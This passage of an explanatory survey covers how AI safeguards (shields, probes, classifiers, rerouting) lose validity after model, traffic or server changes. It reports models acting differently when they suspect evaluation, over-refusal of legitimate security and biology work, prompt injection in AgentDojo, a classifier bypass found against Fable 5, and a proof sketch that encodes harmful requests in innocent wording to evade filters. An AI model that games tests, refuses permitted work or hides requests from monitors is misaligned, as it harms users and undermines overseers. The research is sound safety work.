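The robot would have to retreat from the Edge 10,000 times before the shield allowed it to approach the stairs, and it would fall about 2,000 of those times. Galesloot and colleagues chose this formula for simplicity and mention that other statistical methods can give narrower intervals. Even with those methods, the rarest and most dangerous states will tend to have the least data.

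They used the shield to improve an existing policy from recorded data, without first trying out the new policy. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and raised both average and worst-case performance. The benefit was largest when there was little data.

These intervals account for limited data but not for change. If someone polishes the floor, the old data gives no information about the new surface. Collecting more data beforehand makes the problem worse in one respect, because it narrows the intervals around the old probabilities. Engineers have to widen the intervals deliberately to cover a future change. The method also takes as given which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If the robot moves to a building where a single step from Far can end in a fall, no interval covers that transition.

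Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use models that predict a region of possible behaviour instead of a single path, and propose a way to adjust that region after a design change. Engineers add uncertain terms to an ordinary model and look for the smallest uncertainty that puts every measured run inside the predicted region. When a supplier's part changes, they first enlarge the uncertainty by a cautious amount, then recalibrate it once they have measurements of the new part, without rebuilding the model.

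An earlier safety proof still applies if the new region lies inside the old one. If it extends beyond the old one, engineers have to repeat the safety check with the larger region. Lützow and colleagues also prove that engineers can combine models of separate parts without losing the guarantee, so for a system of five parts with three variants each, they can analyse 15 variants instead of 243 combinations. The team demonstrated the approach on a test bench for car brakes, where updated uncertainty sets accounted for late design changes. The guarantee is statistical, so it depends on test runs that resemble the brakes' actual use.

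### Reusing parts of an old proof

If developers change the verified network itself, they need a new proof, but much of the old one may still be usable if the change is small.

In the simplest case, the old proof established a margin larger than the change can remove. Suppose a verifier showed that whenever an obstacle is close, a policy scores "brake" at least 0.3 higher than "drive on". Developers then round the network's weights to save memory, and can show that this changes each score by at most 0.1. The gap between the two scores shrinks by at most 0.2, so the policy still brakes and the developers don't have to run the verifier again.

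When the original proof has too little slack to cover a change to the network, the verifier can still reuse its earlier search. Some verifiers split the input space into smaller and smaller regions until they can prove each one. This search forms a tree whose leaves are the proved regions. For a slightly different network, the verifier can start with those leaves and skip the larger regions on which it failed before. If every split makes two regions, nearly half of the attempts in the original search were such failures, so skipping them can at best roughly halve the work.

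Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save more time by also removing splits that contributed little to the original proof. On networks with rounded weights, their program was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu networks. The new verdict is as reliable as one from scratch, because the verifier still has to prove the property in every region for the new network.

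Corsi and colleagues spent 1.4 to 2.3 hours verifying one policy. A 3.8-fold speedup would cut that to between 22 and 36 minutes, but this is probably optimistic for a retrained policy. Rounding changes every weight only slightly, whereas further training can change a policy's behaviour across whole regions, so the old splits may be in the wrong places. The method doesn't help when the environment model changes, unless the new statement to be proved is close to the old one.

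### Cheaper proofs and the environment model

AI systems can now write many proofs that used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this work with the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than the absence of certain security flaws, but the comparison still suggests that proofs now take much less effort.

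If a proof takes less time to compute, its stored result doesn't have to remain valid as long to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, an analysis that took one hour instead of ten would make up the time it took after a little over two hours of use instead of 21.5. Developers could then verify a controller again after every update, instead of postponing updates or relying on an old proof for new software.

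Software is an easier case because the rules of a programming language define what a program does, so a proof about memory use can start from those rules. But the proofs still have conditions. One of the October results shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread and the input is no longer than a set size. The proof doesn't cover a user who runs several threads at once.

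No rulebook defines how hard a car can brake. An AI system asked to prove the braking function safe for a = 5 would succeed in rainy or dry weather, and the proof checker would rightly accept the proof. A language model can suggest that rain matters and draft a better model of braking. Zheng and colleagues recommend using AI for such drafts, but want engineers to compare every AI-written specification with the system's observed behaviour and revise it as the system and its surroundings change.

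Writing proofs was already a modest part of the work on adaptive shields. Of the 32 statements that Feng and colleagues had to prove for their four tasks, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. They consider it harder to design a shield for a realistic range of conditions, which usually requires knowledge of the field. AI might prove a new theorem for redesigned brakes in minutes, but someone would still have to measure how hard the car brakes on a wet road.

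## When trained classifiers stay valid after the model or its traffic changes

A trained classifier is backed only by a measured error rate, without the stated assumptions that let engineers work out which changes would invalidate a proof. Developers therefore usually have to measure that rate again after the model or its traffic changes.

The rate can change because developers update the guarded model, users start sending different inputs, or attackers learn what the classifier misses. A model update affects probes much more than classifiers that read text, because a probe reads activations, and what each activation represents depends on the model's weights. A request for a nerve-agent recipe is the same text whichever model receives it, so developers can carry a text classifier over to a new model. If the classifier also reads answers, they still need to check it on the new model's writing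 style.

Suppose a model has only two activations. Harmful requests produce values near (2, 0) and harmless ones produce values near (−2, 0), so a probe with weights (1, 0) scores them about 2 and −2. An update then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, moving harmful requests to about (0, 2) and harmless ones to about (0, −2). The model still separates the two groups perfectly, but the old probe now scores both about 0, and the software doesn't report an error.

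### How often updates break a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes on them. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones (the "refusal" probe).

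Five of the twelve updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Duan trained LoRA weights for following instructions, for refusing unsafe requests and for removing personal information, and tested each set both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. The last update trained LoRA weights for safety on top of a quantized model.

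Each probe read one of six layers, and Duan trained it five times on different samples of the data. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Before the full run, Duan decided to include only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. A fall of 0.05 or more counts as a big drop, and a probe that ends up below 0.70 counts as unusable.

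| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA as a separate add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it evidently preserves most of the activations too. It was also the easier case for re-verifying proofs about networks. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, so the activations may no longer match those the probe was trained on.

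The frequency of big drops varied as much across tasks as across updates. Big drops occurred in 57 percent of cells for the personal-information probe, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for the refusal probe. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests therefore did little damage to the probe that detects them. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature of the text that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model specifically on text containing personal information.

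A classifier's AUC can fall only slightly while its detection rate falls sharply at the strict thresholds that developers use in practice. Over all updates, the harmful-request probe's AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but its detection rate at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The study is smaller than its number of cells suggests, because the 30 cells within each of its 84 combinations of model, task and update differ only in layer and training sample. The published confidence intervals treat every cell as independent, so they are too narrow. The gap between 2 percent and 43 percent is too wide for this to matter much, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and the probes were linear and read a single token. The study does not show whether the more elaborate probes that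 Google and Reflection AI built would hold up better.

### Moving the activations back

In most cases, fine-tuning had moved the signal that a probe needs without erasing it, as in the example with two activations. Duan trained new probes on the updated models for 42 cells, and the median one recovered 98 percent of the lost performance. If fine-tuning had erased the information, the new probes would have failed as well.

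Retraining needs labelled examples. Duan also tested a cheaper repair without labels:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the updated model, and record the activations at the layer that the probe reads.
2. Fit a map that converts each prompt's new activations into its old ones.
3. During operation, apply the map first and then the old probe.

In the example, pairs such as (2, 0) and (0, 2) would show the quarter turn, and the map would reverse it. Developers don't need to know which prompts are harmful to fit the map, and the same map works for every probe at that layer. If the map is a matrix, they can multiply it into a linear probe's weights beforehand, so it adds no computation at runtime.

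Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe hadn't lost enough AUC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the probe above 0.70. Realignment did much better than that on the worst-affected task, where personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to about 0.86, the same as before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching each prompt with itself.

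AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a repaired probe may rank requests as well as before while scoring them all slightly higher, which would cause more false alarms. Developers need to check the threshold on harmless traffic after a repair. They also have to keep the old model, or at least its recorded activations, because fitting the map requires those activations.

Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When rechecking was limited to 30 percent of the cells, the program found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler selection methods. On a model it had not seen, it ranked the cells only slightly better than a table of past averages. Duan recommends using the program to decide which probes to test first, but not as a replacement for testing.

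### Probes that work on more than one model

Realignment needs a new map for every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map by changing what the probe reads. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

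angle = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Here u is the new text's activations and v is an anchor's. If an update rotates u and v together by 90 degrees, the angle between them stays the same, so a probe trained on angles gives the same score as before. The method also works between models of different sizes, because 300 anchors always produce 300 angles. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers before computing the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond. Setting up a new model takes one pass over the anchors and no labels.

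In the safety tests, a probe predicted whether a separate classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts, an angle-based probe trained on the same model had an AUC of 0.949, and one transferred from another model had 0.864. On Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. On average, the transferred probes kept 85 percent of the same-model probes' margin over 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Ordinary probes transferred between two models with the same number of activations did no better than chance.

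Transfer was less reliable for models outside the original pool. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUC was 0.575 on BeaverTails and 0.669 on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models produced few unsafe answers to test on. The clearest failure was on a mathematics task in which the probe predicts, partway through a solution, whether the solution will be correct. The transferred probe scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probe failed to detect it. A developer without labelled examples from GPT-OSS could not have noticed this failure, so portable probes still need labelled test data from each new model, even though they don't need new training labels.

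Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment and found that angle-based probes degraded less than ordinary ones after fine-tuning. They used the dataset behind Duan's refusal probe, which updates had damaged less than Duan's other probes. The result would be more convincing if they had shown it on a probe for personal information.

### Same weights, different numbers

A probe can classify the same input differently even if the model hasn't changed. Graphics processors round the results of additions, so the total depends on the order of the additions, which depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using different batch sizes and three number formats.

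Only 0.076 percent of the probe's verdicts differed between two server configurations when it read the end of the prompt, but 2.8 percent differed when it read the twentieth token of the answer. Even then, rounding had little direct effect on the probe, since about 0.15 percent of verdicts differed where both runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9 percent where the text had diverged. Language models often have two nearly equal candidates for the next token, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two answers then continue differently. Changing only the batch size made a quarter of the answers diverge by the twentieth token with a common 16-bit format, but changed no tokens or verdicts with 32-bit numbers.

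Overall accuracy does not show most of these changes in verdicts. At the twentieth token, it moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, which are easier tasks than telling hacking from legitimate security work, and no batch was larger than 16. Safety probes on busy servers may be less stable.

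One configuration failed completely because Gemma-3-4B produced activations too large for one of the 16-bit formats, and most of the stored values became "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether such a value is above a threshold returns false. A probe that blocks only high scores would then let every request through, unless the developers made invalid scores trigger the fallback.

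### New traffic and what an alarm means

Changes in what users send affect text classifiers as well as probes. Google's probes failed on long prompts after training on short ones. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on either BeaverTails or Toxic-chat and tested them on the other, with the model unchanged. Ordinary probes had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.93 when the training and test data came from the same collection. This drop was larger than most of those caused by fine-tuning in Duan's study, though the tasks differ. Toxic-chat texts were further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails texts were, so distance from known examples could serve as a warning that needs no labels.

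A threshold can fail on new traffic even if the ranking remains good. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined this for agents, where one task can give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5 percent, a harmless task with ten checks is interrupted 40 percent of the time, and one with twenty checks 64 percent of the time. An agent that takes on longer tasks will therefore be interrupted more often, even if the probe and its error rate per check stay the same.

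Developers who want to limit false alarms per task have to set the threshold using scores for whole tasks. Suppose they set it at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. If more than 5 percent of all harmless tasks would score above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did is less than 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5 percent at m = 59, so they need at least 59 tasks to be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of harmless tasks will cause a false alarm. For a limit of 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. Ten runs of the same task don't count as ten independent tasks, because their scores are likely to be similar.

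Gao applied this to four benchmarks. On one with web-browsing agents, a probe had an AUC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10 percent limit on false alarms. Another benchmark, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, and the probe predicts whether the agent will follow them. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10 percent produced 18.7 percent with the probe alone and 20 percent when Gao combined it with a text-based monitor. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and agent but had different user tasks. Gao calculates that chance would produce a gap as large as the probe's about 0.2 percent of the time.

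A different probe on AgentDojo had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack when its threshold was set for 5 percent false alarms. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses only one, usually a strict one. The test was small and unusually demanding, since each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so it doesn't establish that probes fail on agents in general. On two other benchmarks, adding a probe to text-based features clearly raised detection at the 5 percent false-alarm limit, in one case from 38 to 64 percent.

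Attackers change the traffic on purpose. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that works, requests the classifier misses can go from rare to common within a day. The error rate on last month's attacks is then a poor guide to the current one, and realignment doesn't help because the activations haven't shifted. Gao leaves adaptive attacks as an open problem. The practical response is to collect the new attacks, retrain the classifier on them, and have red-teamers attack it again.

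### Whether offline tests resemble deployment

Retesting is only useful if the test resembles deployment, and newer models often recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute describes its testing of models before release in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

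Considering that it might be in a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and misinforming it about the test's purpose made them worse.

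A newer model shows some evidence of the opposite pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed. This was a quick experiment in a single environment. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

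This matters less for classifiers that detect customer misuse, because a harmful request is harmful regardless of the model's test awareness. It matters more for probes that detect misbehaviour by the model, because developers have to create most of the bad examples in tests. If all the bad examples come from tests and all the good ones from ordinary use, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting test awareness instead of misbehaviour. It would then miss misbehaviour in deployment, where the model lacks that awareness. Including good behaviour from tests in the training data would remove that shortcut, but developers would still need real incidents to confirm that the probe works. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes the same point about probes for test awareness, which also have to be validated on deployment data.

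In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers try to make the test more realistic by having a new model continue the opening of real conversations, with identifying details removed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a model asked whether it was being tested answered yes in at least 98.9 percent of standard safety tests but in only 5.4 percent of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was about as low as in real ones. The method is harder to apply to agents, because their tool calls would also have to be simulated realistically. As OpenAI notes, it also covers only risks common enough to appear in current traffic, whereas the attacks a misuse classifier is meant to detect are very rare. Outside evaluators generally cannot use the method because, as OpenAI acknowledges,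 companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

### When to test again, and with what data

Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. The other studies suggest further triggers:

| Event | What to check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization or a new server configuration | A sample of verdicts, and whether all scores are valid numbers | The same prompts, run before and after |
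| Fine-tuning | Every probe, and the thresholds after any repair | Labelled test prompts, unlabelled prompts run through both versions, recent harmless traffic |
| A new base model | New or transferred probes, and text classifiers that read answers | Labelled answers from the new model |
| New users, languages, tools or prompt lengths | Detection and false alarms on the new traffic | A labelled sample of that traffic |
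| Longer agent tasks or more retries | False alarms per task | Complete harmless tasks |
| A new attack or an incident | Detection of the attack and its variants | Incident records and fresh red-teaming |
| A change in the usage policy | All classifiers that enforce it | Old examples with new labels |

Incidents reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in use.

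Old labels remain useful after a model update if the classifier judges requests, since the requests are the same. If it judges answers, the updated model will write different ones, and someone has to label those. An automated procedure such as Reflection AI's reduces the labeling work.

The amount of data limits what a retest can detect. With 100 attacks, a measured detection rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so developers could easily miss a fall to 85 percent. Running the same attacks before and after an update makes the comparison more sensitive, because developers can see which verdicts changed.

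Between retests, developers can watch the share of traffic that the classifier flags. They can easily investigate a sudden rise by reading the flagged conversations, but a fall could mean either fewer attacks or more misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations helps only if misses are fairly common. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack that got through, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Developers therefore have to keep testing the classifier with their own attacks.

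## What cheap checks cost in coverage

A barrier function for the braking car can be correct and up to date and still lead to poor braking. If the engineers allowed for rain, the car brakes earlier than it needs to on a dry road. If they never analysed ice, the check passes a car that can't stop in time on ice. If their specification only forbids hitting what is in front, the car may brake so hard that a truck hits it from behind.

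Shields, classifiers and rules for agents have the same three weaknesses. They block safe cases because the analysis was cautious, they run in situations that nobody analysed, and they miss hazards that nobody specified. Reducing one weakness often makes another worse.

### The price of designing for the worst case

Engineers can prevent the wet-road crash by assuming a = 3 m/s² everywhere. At 20 m/s the car then has to keep a gap of 66.7 metres, although on a dry road it can stop in 40.

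The required gap grows by two thirds at every speed. A car 40 metres from an obstacle can drive at no more than 15.5 m/s instead of 20, and a car whose sensors see 60 metres ahead has a top speed of 19 m/s instead of 24.5. If the road is wet a tenth of the time, these limits apply without any benefit the rest of the time.

The cautious design still doesn't cover ice. Covering it would mean setting a = 1, and the car would then need 200 metres, which few drivers would accept on a dry road. Widening the model leaves fewer situations unanalysed but blocks more of them needlessly, so at some point engineers have to stop widening it and leave the remaining situations to a sensor, a fallback or the driver. Measuring the road during the drive avoids part of this trade-off if the measurement comes early enough.

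### What merging and compression give away

Storing analysis results compactly can also reduce coverage. Suppose the analysis of a controller finds two unsafe squares, each one unit wide, separated by one unit both horizontally and vertically. The smallest square that contains both is three units wide. With that square stored instead, the runtime check looks up one region rather than two, but it treats 9 square units as unsafe when only 2 are.

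When Corsi and colleagues merged the unsafe regions in which their shield runs, the proof stayed sound because merging only adds safe states to the unsafe group. When the shield ran at every step, it changed 5 to 11 percent of the actions. After merging, it ran in 29 to 45 percent of steps. If the share of changed actions stayed the same, the shield was needed in only about an eighth to a third of the steps in which it ran. Merging accounts for only some of the unnecessary runs, because even before merging, a region with a single unsafe input counts as unsafe throughout.

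The surplus only adds computing time here, because the shield lets safe actions through. A robot that instead braked in every unproven region would do so in 29 to 45 percent of steps.

The neural networks that replaced the ACAS Xu tables can differ from a table in either direction, so compression may remove a necessary warning as well as add a needless one.

### Why the figures can't be compared

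Researchers measure these losses differently for each kind of check:

| Check | Safe situations blocked | Situations not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Safe actions replaced, or the fall in task success | Time spent in states, or with transitions, that the model lacks |
| Barrier function | Share of the largest possible safe set that the certified set leaves out | Time during which the system departs from its model |
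| Classifier | Share of harmless exchanges flagged | Share of traffic unlike the training and test data |
| Rules for agents | Legitimate tool calls denied, or tasks left unfinished | Tool calls, or sequences of calls, that no rule addresses |

The table has no column for unspecified hazards because they don't appear in the check's records. If no rule forbids an event, the check records no violation. Developers learn about these hazards from accidents, red-teaming and reviews of what could go wrong.

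Even when the loss of coverage can be measured, the percentage depends on which states are counted. For speeds up to 20 m/s and gaps up to 100 metres, the cautious braking function certifies 90 percent of the states from which the car can stop on a dry road. Losing the other 10 percent means the car has to keep two thirds more distance. Counting gaps up to 200 metres raises the certified share to 95 percent without changing how the car drives.

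The share of states left uncertified also differs from the share of actions replaced, and both differ from the drop in task success. FEARL's analysis left up to 21 percent of the input space uncertified, but its shield replaced at most 1.1 percent of actions. Those replacements still lowered one controller's success rate by 12 percentage points.

When an agent's rules don't cover a situation, the default determines which kind of error can result. The policy language Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, so a forgotten case becomes a false alarm. A system that acts only on listed triggers, such as AgentSpec, lets the same case through and may miss an unsafe action.

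### Rare misuse and the meaning of a flag

A classifier can make few mistakes and still be wrong nearly every time it raises a flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 0.05 percent of all exchanges, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system, and catches 90 of the harmful ones. Of its 5,000 flags, 4,910 (98.2 percent) are on harmless exchanges.

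This classifier is good by the usual measures, detecting 90 percent of harmful exchanges and flagging only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags to only 2 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.5 percent. If misuse were ten times as common, about 15 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Developers don't control how common misuse is, and they seldom know it.

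These proportions limit what an operator can reasonably do about a flag. Banning the user after every flag would punish about 55 innocent people for each real offender. Reviewing each flag by hand for two minutes would take 167 hours. Much worse proportions are acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, because that stage refuses nobody. If it escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, the second classifier would check 550,000 exchanges to find at most 100 harmful ones.

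### Refusing, escalating and rerouting

Refusal takes almost no computation, but a harmless user gets no help, and one refusal can end an entire job in an automated research pipeline. Escalating to a larger classifier or a person spares some harmless users a refusal but adds delay, and someone still has to decide how to handle cases that remain doubtful. The operator can also pass the request to a weaker model, which makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has.

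Anthropic chose rerouting for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect the model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a *safety margin*. More than 95 percent of sessions involved no rerouting.

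That average doesn't show which users were most affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist was mostly using Opus 4.8, though a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. The 5 percent figure counts sessions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05 percent of exchanges in the earlier example. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests.

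Rerouting lowers performance in the areas it covers. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Users can also trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic explains that the classifiers in the later Opus 5 and 5.5 also read files, search results and the model's stored memory.

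Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the retraining gave programmers more false alarms in return for little added security.

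In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but published no detection rates from before and after the change. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. A later version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards still triggered more readily than those of Opus 5.

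### False alarms on security and biology work

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on the policy. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. Blocking a penetration tester is therefore correct under the policy, even though it prevents a safe use. Anthropic intends the classifiers to allow debugging and log analysis, so it counts blocks on those tasks as false positives.

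*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a test of 542 biology prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for nearly everyone and answer 144 for anyone. For the remaining 149, the right response depends on who is asking. The model should answer verified researchers but refuse the general public.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students made to language models while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. The models refused 12.2 percent overall, with evasive or uselessly vague answers counted as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

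Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for those who didn't. Removing those statements from the same requests cut the rate to 13.7 percent. Attackers also claim to have permission, so there is some reason to distrust the claim. A verified login would be better evidence, as with the hospital agent.

The three models in that study date from 2024, and the researchers measured the models' answers rather than a separate classifier, so the percentages are poor estimates for current products. The pattern is more likely to persist, because defenders still have to write about exploits and malware in much the same words as attackers.

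*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in sets of three that describe the same kind of task but have different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

A high refusal rate doesn't imply good judgement, since a model could reach it by refusing everything. The researchers therefore subtract the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65 percent smaller than for earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dangerous targets, which suggests that the extra refusals were for harmless work. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's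 models carried the same reason code. The researchers take this as a sign that the refusals depend more on how users reach the model than on the model's reasoning about each case.

Their score counts every refusal of a prompt about a dangerous target as a success, even though these prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote.

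A low false-alarm rate needs the same scrutiny. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a biosecurity check for AI agents that plan genetic changes. The check refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 1.03 percent if the plans are independent. But the plans fill fixed templates with different details, and the developers found and fixed two ways that other wordings could trigger wrongful refusals. The result also doesn't measure how many hazards the check catches, because a filter that passed everything would also refuse none of these plans.

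False-alarm rates don't transfer reliably between systems either. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defence could cause many refusals on one model and few on another. Rule-based checks of the prompt text were the most likely to block safe requests. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on the combination of model and check they plan to deploy.

### A theoretical limit on cheap filters

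Better data can reduce both false alarms and misses, but possibly not to zero. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can block every harmful prompt while letting harmless ones through. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The filter can study the model's answers during training, but has no access to its weights or activations in use.
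- Harmless prompts vary enough that their wording contains many arbitrary choices.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers working in parallel.

In one such puzzle, the task is to find the result of squaring a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The number n is the product of two large primes that only the puzzle's creator knows. As far as anyone knows, a solver has to do the squarings one after another, but the creator can use the primes to find the result faster.

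As a small example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, start from 2 and set t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator, who knows the factors 7 and 11, can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, t can be a billion and the creator still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

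In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then writes an innocent prompt, using those digits to make arbitrary choices such as whether to write "begin" or "start". The result is statistically almost the same as any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

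A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this disguised prompt from a harmless one. If it blocks more prompts to be safe, it must block practically the same share of harmless prompts as disguised ones.

One reply is that this is a worst-case result. The theorem uses a model built to decode such messages, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem doesn't predict how many attacks a filter will miss on an existing model. A language model couldn't do a billion squarings while reading a prompt without running code. An agent could write a program to do them, but a monitor that reads tool calls might notice. Ball and colleagues respond that seemingly artificial weaknesses have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts.

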